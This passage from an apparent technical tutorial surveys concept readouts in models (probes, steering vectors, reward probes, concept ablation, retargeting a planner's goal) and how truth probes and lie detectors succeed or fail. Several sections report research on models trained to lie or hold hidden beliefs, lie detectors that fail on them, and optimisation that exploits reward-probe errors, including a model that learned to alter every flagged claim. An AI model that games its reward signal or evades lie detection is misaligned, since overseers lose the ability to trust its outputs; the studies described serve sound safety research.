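Preferences come closer to that case, because people can choose the better of two answers without being able to explain why. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, asked five language models which answer people had preferred. On HH-RLHF, one collection of chatbot answers, even the largest model (14 billion parameters) did no better than chance. Probes trained on 500 labelled pairs were right 57–62% of the time, close to the 63% of the time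 that people agree with each other. Tuning the prompt automatically hardly helped the two models tested this way.

This advantage did not hold on another collection, Nectar, where the 14-billion-parameter model was right 89.9% of the time when asked directly, compared with 75.3% for a probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A LoRA classifier trained on the small model with the same 500 labels reached 85.5%. The probe beat LoRA by 1 and 5 points on the other two collections. A user can find out which case applies by asking the model about the labelled examples before training anything.

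For judgements that differ from mainstream taste, it also matters whether the model has already been trained on preferences. Using preferences from a culturally varied group of people, Galatolo and Beloucif found a clear difference between the pretrained model's average activations for chosen and rejected answers. The difference was much smaller or absent after the usual preference training, so a probe on the pretrained version is also worth trying for unusual preferences.

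Company reports provide another example of a model's internal features being more informative than its answers. Hazenoot and colleagues' probes were on average 6.1 points more accurate than the same models' yes-or-no answers. Some of that gain may come from using labels to set the probes' cut-off, which wasn't done for the yes-or-no answers. But the probes' AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also higher in all twelve comparisons.

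The case for probes is strongest when a system has to check every input cheaply. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes detected cyberattack requests about as well as a prompted Gemini model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Trying eight other prompts did not significantly improve Gemini's results. Running a probe first and passing its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash check every input.

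### A short procedure

1. Label a few dozen examples from the setting where the system will run, and set them aside for the final test.
2. If the model takes instructions, write the behaviour as a prompt and try it on other labelled examples. Stop there if it is accurate and cheap enough.
3. If it isn't, choose by the job: a probe to recognise something, a part model to locate it, a steering vector to change the output, or a CAV to check what an existing decision depends on.
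4. Use separate examples to choose the layer, threshold or strength. With too few for that, use a middle layer and the difference of means.
5. With a hundred or more labels and the means to train, fit a small fine-tune on the same examples and keep whichever does better on validation examples. Use the final test only once, on the method chosen.

The robot's owner wants the position of a cup's handle. If the robot already has a model that takes both text and pictures, asking it to mark the handle is easy to try. A plain image network can't take a text request, and a probe on whole photographs doesn't give a position. A part graph would need boxes around whole cups for tuning, so matching patches with a frozen DINOv3 is a better start. The owner outlines the handle in three photographs, with the cup turned a different way and in a different part of each picture, and tests the result on about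 twenty others from the robot's camera. If the resulting outlines are too rough for gripping, the next step is to add more labels and fine-tune a detector.

Suppose a museum wants its chatbot to stop talking down to visitors. Staff can recognise a condescending answer but disagree about how to define one. They label 200 of the chatbot's answers, set 50 aside, and first try instructing the chatbot to treat visitors as equals. If this helps but some condescending answers remain, they can prompt the model to judge the other 150 answers and compare its verdicts with those of a probe cross-validated on the same answers. If the probe does better, staff can use it to check every answer and have the chatbot rewrite the doubtful ones. A steering vector is worth trying only if the rewritten answers are still condescending. The museum would then have to rate steered answers at several strengths for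 accuracy and fluency as well as tone.

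## Using the recovered concept as a training signal or a goal

The museum in the last example used its probe to check answers that the chatbot had already written. It could also use the probe's score as a reward and train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The probe would then have to be accurate on more kinds of answers than the chatbot writes now, because training moves the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answers that nobody labelled.

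### Why a good ranking is not enough

Suppose the museum's probe ranks almost all pairs of answers correctly but gives its top score to any answer that thanks the visitor five times, however condescending the rest is. If one answer in 1,000 does this, the flaw hardly lowers the AUC, and there is only a 5% chance that the museum's 50 test answers include an example. Now suppose the chatbot writes several answers to each question and a program picks the one with the highest score. The chance that it picks such an answer is 1% with 10 answers to choose from and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make these answers even more common, because each reward for one makes the next more likely.

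*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the effect in a small numerical example. Selecting harder on an imperfect score first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the selection settles on a rare, bad output that the score overrates. With another score, whose largest error is on an already common output, the true reward falls from the start.

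The number of labels limits how much optimisation a reward can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure optimisation by K, the KL divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original model's. Picking the best of N answers corresponds to K = log N − (N−1)/N, which is 2.5 for 32 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

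σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, 100 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ and 10,000 allow 4.5σ. With 100 comparisons, the limit stops rising at K = 5.3, which is about the same as picking the best of 550 answers. Optimising harder than that can only exploit the score's errors.

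This simplified model assumes that a label on one response gives no information about any other response. The assumption is weaker with pretrained features, because a probe can generalise from labelled answers to similar ones. But the best achievable gain grew just as slowly in experiments. Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller pretrained models on the labels and tested them on new prompts. The gain grew roughly with √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well.

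### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues used probes to train a chatbot, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims. Their system works in four steps:

1. One probe marks each stretch of the chatbot's answer that makes a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If the probability is at least 0.7, the chatbot has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
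3. A reward probe scores the continuation. Corrections and retractions have separate probes, because a good correction must also supply the right fact.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring continuations more likely.

The chatbot writes 32 continuations for each flagged claim, and training compares each continuation's reward with the average for all 32. If there were only four continuations and they earned 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be 0.4, so training would encourage the first strongly and the second slightly, and discourage the other two.

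The probes measure only whether a continuation resolves the false claim, so the reward needs other terms. The original Gemma model also judges each continuation. Illegible text earns −0.2, and vague text earns 0 whatever the probe's score. To balance retractions and corrections, Prasad and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for retractions and increase the penalty whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. Without the penalty, retracting would be an easier way to earn reward, since 69% of the untrained model's retractions were good but only 15% of its corrections were.

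The results during training show why this was necessary. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted 50% of caught errors, up from 13%, but properly corrected 3%, down from 4%. By step 360, after the penalty had time to take effect, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

Training against a readout can make it less informative, because the model may learn to change the reading without changing the behaviour. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. It can still write text that misleads the probe, but within 360 steps its corrections also improved according to an outside grader. The researchers warn that this may change with more optimisation.

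### Where the 58% reduction came from

The trained system made 58% fewer unsupported claims than the original model. In this test, it wrote 32 continuations for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to help choose one. The average counts over three runs show what contributed to the reduction:

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
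| Trained model, without corrections in its text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections added as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims it resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction came indirectly: once an answer contains a correction, the model makes fewer errors in the rest of it, perhaps because the correction leads it to generate text more carefully. This effect needs detectors but only partly depends on training. The original model made 31% fewer unsupported claims when the same detectors were used and its own untrained corrections were added to its text. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and choosing among 32 continuations added roughly one more percentage point.

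The detectors caught 56% of the errors that remained in the text. Of the errors caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Out of every 100 errors, the model therefore corrected or retracted about 32 and mishandled about 24, and the detectors missed 44.

The model also became worse at defending true claims. The detectors wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model maintained 38% of these, but the trained model maintained almost none. Maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0, so the model learned to change flagged claims whether or not they were false. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case and then kept retracting its own statements.

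Other side effects were small. Without added corrections, the trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the same model, with the same prompts, had labelled the training data and graded these tests, so any consistent mistake in its labels would count as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

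### Many labels, used more cheaply

This result relied on far more than a few labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model with web search, checked about 5 million claims to provide labels for the detectors. It also graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions, nearly all of which were used to train the reward probes. The probes get more use out of expensive labels.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, counting only search fees of $35 per 1,000 requests. Their comparison leaves out the 659,000 grades used as labels, which would have cost about $23,000 at the same fee with one search per grade. Including them reduces the saving for a single run from 90-fold to about 13-fold, though later runs can reuse the probes.

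The probes also gave better rewards than the model's own written grades. The untrained model wrote 256 continuations for each flagged claim, and using the probes to help choose one raised the share of caught errors it resolved from 17% to 34%. Using Gemma's written grades instead raised it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on such grades made the model produce more false claims.

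Fine-tuning on the data used for the reward probes was less effective than reinforcement learning. It reduced unsupported claims by 39% with corrections added to the text, though the researchers tested it only once. Without corrections, it reduced them by 10%, compared with 31% for reinforcement learning.

### A readout that is not the goal

Probes can also help with training without defining the reward. Reinforcement learning often uses a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that the reward for each attempt can be compared with that estimate. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a linear probe on the activations of the model being trained as the critic. The probe's estimates correlated at 0.83 with the target values, slightly better than the estimates of seven larger, non-linear probes, and refitting it as the model changes takes little compute. Errors in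 a critic make training less efficient or less stable, but the model is not trained to raise the critic's estimate.

A recovered concept can also guide a search without changing the model's weights. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that less than 1% of the entries in an activation were enough to predict whether a model would solve a problem. They found other entries that tracked whether the latest step had made success more or less likely, and used these to choose between partial solutions.

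Setting the top 1% of the first kind to zero in one early layer cut accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 37%, while doing the same to random entries did no harm. This suggests that the model uses these entries in its reasoning. The researchers caution that the selected entries may partly be ones with unusually large values, in which case removing them would lower accuracy for other reasons.

### Rewards from a dozen examples

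*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) is much closer to the case of someone with few labels. Its method starts with examples of answers that do or don't meet some criterion. It records the outputs of a model's attention heads on these examples, averages these outputs and searches for the heads that matter most for the judgement. To score a new answer, it inserts the averages at those heads and asks the model whether the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the probability that the model replies "Yes". The weights don't change, and the examples don't have to fit into the prompt.

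With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method was tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 72.0% |
| Asking with 8 examples in the prompt | 74.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples | 73.6% |
| Activation reward model, 12 examples | 76.1% |
| Activation reward model, 130 examples | 77.2% |
| Asking GPT-4o, a larger model | 87.6% |

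Twelve examples gave most of the improvement. The paper argues that the method works best for narrow criteria such as safety, because a few examples can define them. The results on RewardBench don't clearly support this, since accuracy rose by 8 points on reasoning and only 2 on safety. However, safety improved the most on a second benchmark that includes images.

The same paper tests resistance to known flaws by making wrong answers longer, more neatly formatted or more cheerful. When asked directly, Qwen chose the correct answer over a long wrong one in only 1.4% of cases. With 80 examples, the activation reward model did so in 78.4%. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the figure rose from 14.5% to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

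A dozen labels can therefore improve a score, and 80 can largely repair a known flaw. But these benchmarks only test the ranking of given pairs. In training, the model would eventually produce answers unlike any in the benchmark, and the labelled examples don't cover flaws that nobody has noticed yet. A reward built this way is safer for picking the best of a few answers than for thousands of training steps.

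### Keeping a concept out of training

A recovered concept can also specify what a model should not learn. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations during training. For example, suppose someone fine-tunes an image network on striped objects outdoors and plain objects indoors, and has a direction v for "outdoors", scaled to length 1. The method replaces each activation x with x − (x · v)v.

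In the example with two features, ablating v = (0, 1) changes the activations for a striped object outdoors from (1, 1) to (1, 0). A readout whose weights start at zero can then learn only from the stripes, because the "outdoors" entry is always zero during training and so its weight stays at zero. The readout still ignores the background when the user stops the ablation after training.

The result depends on which direction is ablated. If the user's vector for "outdoors" is contaminated with stripes, for example v = (0.6, 0.8), the ablation turns (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12). The readout then learns weights proportional to (0.8, −0.6). When run without the ablation, it gives a striped object 0.8 indoors but only 0.2 outdoors. The user wanted the network to ignore the background but has taught it to treat being outdoors as evidence against stripes.

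Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, aim to change how much a concept contributes to the reward instead of removing it from the activations. They first look for concepts that the training data may reward by accident. They compare the SAE features active in chosen and rejected chatbot answers, then group related features to predict effects such as "training on these data will produce more bold text". The predicted changes matched the actual changes closely across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) and less closely for particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). The analysis exposed examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests.

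They then tested several ways to stop a model from learning such a concept. One is to filter it out of the data. Another is to prompt for the concept during training, so that the model attributes it to the prompt. A third is to steer the model towards the concept during training, which removes the pressure to learn it. Reward shaping instead subtracts a multiple of the concept's score s from the reward r:

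r′ = r − λs.

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, and the reward learned from the data is 1 higher for the one with emojis. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. Subtracting 1 from its reward for the emojis keeps the probability at 50%, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 12%. The same formula with a negative λ strengthens a concept.

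In tests on formatting habits, filtering individual tokens and reward shaping worked best overall, but most methods also affected habits they didn't target. For instance, removing the incentive for bold text also reduced other formatting. Probes tended to detect style in general. SAE features were more specific but reduced the formatting less.

For unsafe requests, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals without making models refuse harmless requests. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers worked less well, and training weakened the effect of the steering vector it relied on. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. The rejected answer in these pairs is often a refusal, so the steering accounts for the refusal and reduces the pressure to unlearn it.

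The methods worked less well on narrow behaviours, such as flattering users who ask about physics. On average, the best method reduced each of the four behaviours tested, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented web links. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the other three were too closely tied to broader habits.

### Aiming a planner at a concept

A more ambitious proposal skips the reward and writes the concept directly into the part of a system that makes plans. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

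1. Find the system's internal concept for the thing people want it to pursue.
2. Find its internal search process, meaning the part that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it.
3. Set that concept as the goal of the search.

A household robot might have a general planner and an internal concept of "cup held by the handle". Setting the concept as the planner's goal would avoid the usual risk that training on a reward produces a system with some other goal. The proposal assumes that the system has a usable version of the concept and a planner that accepts different goals. People must still choose the right goal. Wentworth expects the user's intention to be easier to express in a system's internal terms than human values are. He doesn't consider the method reliable enough for a superintelligence.

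A commenter on the post objected that changing the goal is not enough, because an efficient search relies on learned rules of thumb about which plans to consider. If those rules still favour plans for the old goal, the search may never find a good plan for the new one.

Changing a planner's goal without updating its heuristic can misdirect its search. The A* search algorithm, for example, repeatedly extends the path with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and the heuristic h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose a robot is in room 50 of a corridor with rooms numbered 0 to 100, and h is the distance to its old goal, room 100. If someone changes the goal to room 0 but leaves h alone, the planner examines every room from 51 to 100 before it tries room 49. This only doubles the work in the corridor, but with ten choices at each of ten steps there are ten billion possible plans,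 and a planner that can examine only a thousand of them depends almost entirely on having the right estimate.

Wentworth replied that a planner can generate such estimates automatically by relaxing the problem. For example, it can estimate the distance to any point in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. In the corridor, the rule "distance to the goal" gives new estimates when the goal changes. Such rules depend on the environment but not on the goal, and Wentworth expects a general search process to contain many of them.

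Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that the most efficient systems don't work this way. Stockfish combines search with estimates of which moves lead to a win. Someone could change its goal to finishing with as many pawns as possible, but those estimates would then be useless and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. A retargeted system might therefore lose out to systems that kept their specialised rules. Wentworth answered that such specialised systems wouldn't be general intelligences, which he considers the main danger. Another reader thought that people with good enough tools could retarget all the relevant systems, so the loss of efficiency would matter less.

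The first objector also asked what would happen to the part of the system that sets subgoals. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost goal and letting the search continue setting subgoals. The objector accepted that this could work for a system built that way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The argument about mazes and chess can't settle how much of a trained system's planning carries over to a new goal, because that is an empirical question.

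*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes building the search by hand, which avoids part of the problem. A separate network learns to predict the world, and a fixed search procedure looks for actions whose predicted results score well on the goal. Learned rules of thumb speed up the search, and they are trained to match its output. If the goal changes, people can run the slow search with the new goal and retrain the rules on its results.

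The goal in this design comes from the network's predictions of what a particular person would do. The method looks for simple goals that the person's behaviour achieves much better than random behaviour would. This requires finding the person inside the network's representation of the world, which the post leaves as an open problem. The post also acknowledges that the learned rules could develop goals of their own, and that a system trained as a whole may outperform one built from separate parts. One of the proposal's three contributors later came to see unintended goals in the learned parts as its main problem, and another came to doubt that this kind of design would lead to general intelligence.

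## When the model's concept differs from the intended one

A readout can respond to the wrong thing for several reasons. The table shows four of them for the robot that has to find cup handles.

| Problem | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Activations are the same for cups with and without handles | Readouts stay near chance on new pictures at every layer, even with many correct labels |
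| The model merges it with another concept | Handles and spouts produce the same activations | Readouts find handles, but no set of labels makes them ignore spouts |
| The model has the concept but applies it wrongly | A handle painted on a flat sign counts as a handle | Mistakes occur on particular inputs, and the model's other outputs fit them, so the robot tries to grip the sign |
| The labels pick out a stronger neighbour | The readout detects "sticks out on the right" | The readout fails on conflict examples, but a new one fitted with such examples succeeds |

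The earlier examples of missing concepts were the driving models, which had no separate direction for "facing left", and the film recommender, whose vectors for odd and even release years did no better than guessing. However, a failed linear readout doesn't prove that a concept is missing. In the Othello network, changing the labels from "black" to "mine" was enough to make the linear readout work.

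If a network stores only the sum of "handle" and "spout", a cup with a handle and a jug with a spout both get the value 1, and no weighted sum can separate them. Complete merging is hard to prove, because some untested layer may still separate the two. Badly chosen examples can also produce the same results as a merged concept. Kim and colleagues fitted a "CEO" vector and used it to sort pictures of stripes not used in the fitting, and the top three all showed pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. The network may represent executives and their suits as one concept, or the example pictures may have contained too many suits. Adding pictures of executives in T-shirts and of other people in pinstripes would help show which explanation is right. If a vector fitted to the expanded set no longer favours pinstripes,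 the original examples caused the problem.

Researchers have deliberately given language models false beliefs by editing stored facts. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) describes an edit that made a model write about the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome. The edit changed what the model had stored about the tower, but not its concept of being in a city. A probe for true statements about places would therefore presumably accept "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and correct labels for other buildings wouldn't fix this.

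The clearest evidence of labels picking out a neighbour comes from probes for truth.

### What a truth probe may track instead

A probe for truth could catch a chatbot's false claims, but truth usually correlates with several other properties. In this table, the model "believes" a statement if it would assert that statement when it has no reason not to.

| Statement | True | Likely wording | Widely believed | Model believes it |
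|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wrong date for an obscure battle, learned in training | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the first one and their false counterparts could be tracking any of the four columns.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the probability of the text explains the results. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions of the first two. Truth correlated with the probability of the text at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns a higher probability to France than to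 any other country.

Some probes were trained to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. They recognised true statements about Spanish words, but did worse than chance on some sets where the true statements had less likely wording. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words in the two larger models. These models therefore represent something about truth besides how likely the wording is.

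Negated statements help separate truth from word association. Suppose an activation's first entry measures truth and its second measures how closely the words are associated. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 1) and "Paris is in Japan" gives (0, 0), so the true mean minus the false mean is (1, 1). "Paris is not in Japan" gives (1, 0) and "Paris is not in France" gives (0, 1), so the direction for negated statements is (1, −1), at right angles to the first. Marks and Tegmark saw roughly this pattern in Llama-2-13B. If the model represents association three times as strongly, the two directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are nearly opposite. In either case, pooling both sets of statements gives (1, 0), which tracks only truth.

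A probe trained without negated statements can fail badly on them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% on their negations. Training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negations only to 53–60%.

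### Common belief and the model's own belief

Even a probe that handles "not" correctly may have learned "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online". Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven such alternatives. Labelling can't rule them all out, because people can reliably label only statements they can check. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from common belief.

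In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. If large models acquire a truth feature in the same way, it may partly track how reliable a text seems, so a mistake repeated in otherwise accurate textbooks could count as true.

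A probe may also be more accurate than the model's own beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Reversing his advice gives excellent predictions, but they aren't what he believes. Such a probe is good enough for a user who wants to know which statements are true, but not for one who wants to catch the model lying, because a lie contradicts what the model itself believes. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore cite two conditions for a belief besides carrying information about truth: the model must use the representation, and the representation must be able to be wrong.

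### Without labels, the most prominent feature wins

Searching for beliefs without labels would avoid copying people's mistakes. Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no". The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the sum over all pairs of

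[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss can't single out knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If p⁺ is 1 when h holds and 0 when it doesn't, and p⁻ is the reverse, both terms of the loss are 0 for every pair. Any such property therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and the one the probe learns depends on which is easiest to find in the activations.

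They then tested this by classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the accuracy of three unsupervised methods fell to 50%. Two of the methods detected the random word instead, as did many runs of the third, contrast-consistent search. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

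In a subtler version of the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers for companies, while performing relatively well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency rules would solve the problem, because a model that predicts internet text probably represents many people's beliefs, which can also be consistent.

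Levinstein and Herrmann saw the same failure with plain statements and their negations. Contrast-consistent search reached a low loss, usually by detecting which sentences contained a negation, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. Even labels with mistakes are therefore useful, because they can at least rule out unintended features such as "Banana".

### Models trained to give wrong answers

A model can also represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, the first digit of the sum is one too high, so the model accepts 37 + 25 = 72.

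A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn either "correct" or "what the model is about to say". These concepts differ on Bob's prompts, where the probes, especially in the middle layers, mostly kept tracking the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It still recovered 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, raising the average AUC from 0.53 to about 0.79, with a ceiling of 0.87.

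A truth probe can't supply an answer that the model has failed to compute, so the best score a probe could reach varied by task. On hard questions, a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.99 for the sentiment of reviews but only 0.60 for modular addition.

Mallen and colleagues' result is encouraging, but the fine-tuning changed the models relatively little, which may have left the correct answers unusually easy to read. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The detectors had improved with model capability on prompted lies across 31 models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible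 in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### How truth probes generalise in recent tests

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that probes transfer well from simple statements to other forms, including question answering. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that transfer gets much worse when judging a statement takes even a few more steps of computation.

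*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile such findings by proposing that a model has some truth directions that cover many topics and others that cover only a few. Probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical statements, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction was available, but narrower training examples had selected other directions. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's examples (R² = 0.98).

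von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the confounds directly. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which answered either as the usual assistant or as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says by default. At first, each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

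They also built three tests in which the wrong answer has something else in its favour. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make a wrong answer more likely. In another, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. The last one asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)" with "[11]", so the wrong answer is the one that follows the instruction. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

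| Probe's training examples | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Wrong answer likelier | Character believes it | Wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest answers, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
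| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.032 means that the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. It differs from the top row's probe mainly because its training data add questions where the prompt tells the model always to answer incorrectly. These data include both answers to each question, labelled by whether they are correct, so following the instruction no longer coincides with telling the truth. Llama already had a direction for the intended concept, but the simpler training examples had picked out a direction for a related concept.

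The perfect scores are less surprising because the new training examples are designed to break the link between truth and two of the three confounds. The improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but had an AUC of only 0.171 with the character's prompt. The researchers also discarded questions that the assistant answered incorrectly, so their results can't show whether the new probe tracks truth or the model's default belief.

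### Errors that the labels and the model share

Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false, and their only mistakes are 50 popular misconceptions, which they mark as true. A perfect probe for truth then matches 950 of the labels, while a perfect probe for "commonly believed" matches all 1,000. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the figures become 95,000 and 100,000. More labels from these people only make fitting more certain to select common belief.

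An outside check shows which probe tracks the truth if its mistakes have different causes from those in the original labels. If the user looks up 20 misconceptions in a reliable reference book, the truth probe gets all 20 right and the common-belief probe gets none. Adding these 20 labels to the first 1,000 isn't enough, because common belief would still fit 1,000 of the 1,020 labels and truth only 970. The user has to correct the old labels, give the new ones much more weight, or use the new ones separately to choose between the probes.

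Mallen and colleagues point out that a check can be useful without being more accurate than the existing sources if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a labeller and a probe independently make mistakes 10% of the time. They agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and only 1.2% of those shared answers are wrong. The other 18% can go to an expert. If the two always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and 10% of their shared answers are wrong.

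Shared mistakes are a particular risk when one language model labels examples for a probe on another, since both have probably learned from much of the same text. In the robot example, a person looking at the same blurred photograph may also make the network's mistake. Checking whether the gripper lifted the cup provides information that isn't in the photograph.

### When the model's features correct the labels

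Random mistakes are much less harmful. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and a fraction q of each has the wrong label. The expected difference of means is then

(1 − 2q)(μ₊ − μ₋).

If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the difference between the class means shrinks to 0.4 of its original length but keeps the same direction. Extra labels from the same source still help, although the user needs about 6 times as many (1/0.4²) for the same precision. The probe can be more accurate than its labels because it can't easily reproduce their mistakes. It can lose this advantage if it is flexible enough to memorise each label.

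In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an extra training term that allowed confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The gains were much smaller in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained part of why a readout on frozen features can be more accurate than the weak labels it was fitted to. Let E be the weak labels' average squared error and D the average squared difference between those labels and the fitted readout. If the possible readouts form a convex set that contains the correct one, and the fitted readout is the member of that set closest to the weak labels, then its average squared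 error is at most E − D. For example, if E is 0.20 and D is 0.05, the readout's error is at most 0.15.

If the model lacks the concept, the guarantee fails because the set doesn't contain the correct readout. If the model has a feature that reproduces the labeller's mistakes, such as "commonly believed", the readout can match the labels exactly. D is then 0, and the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

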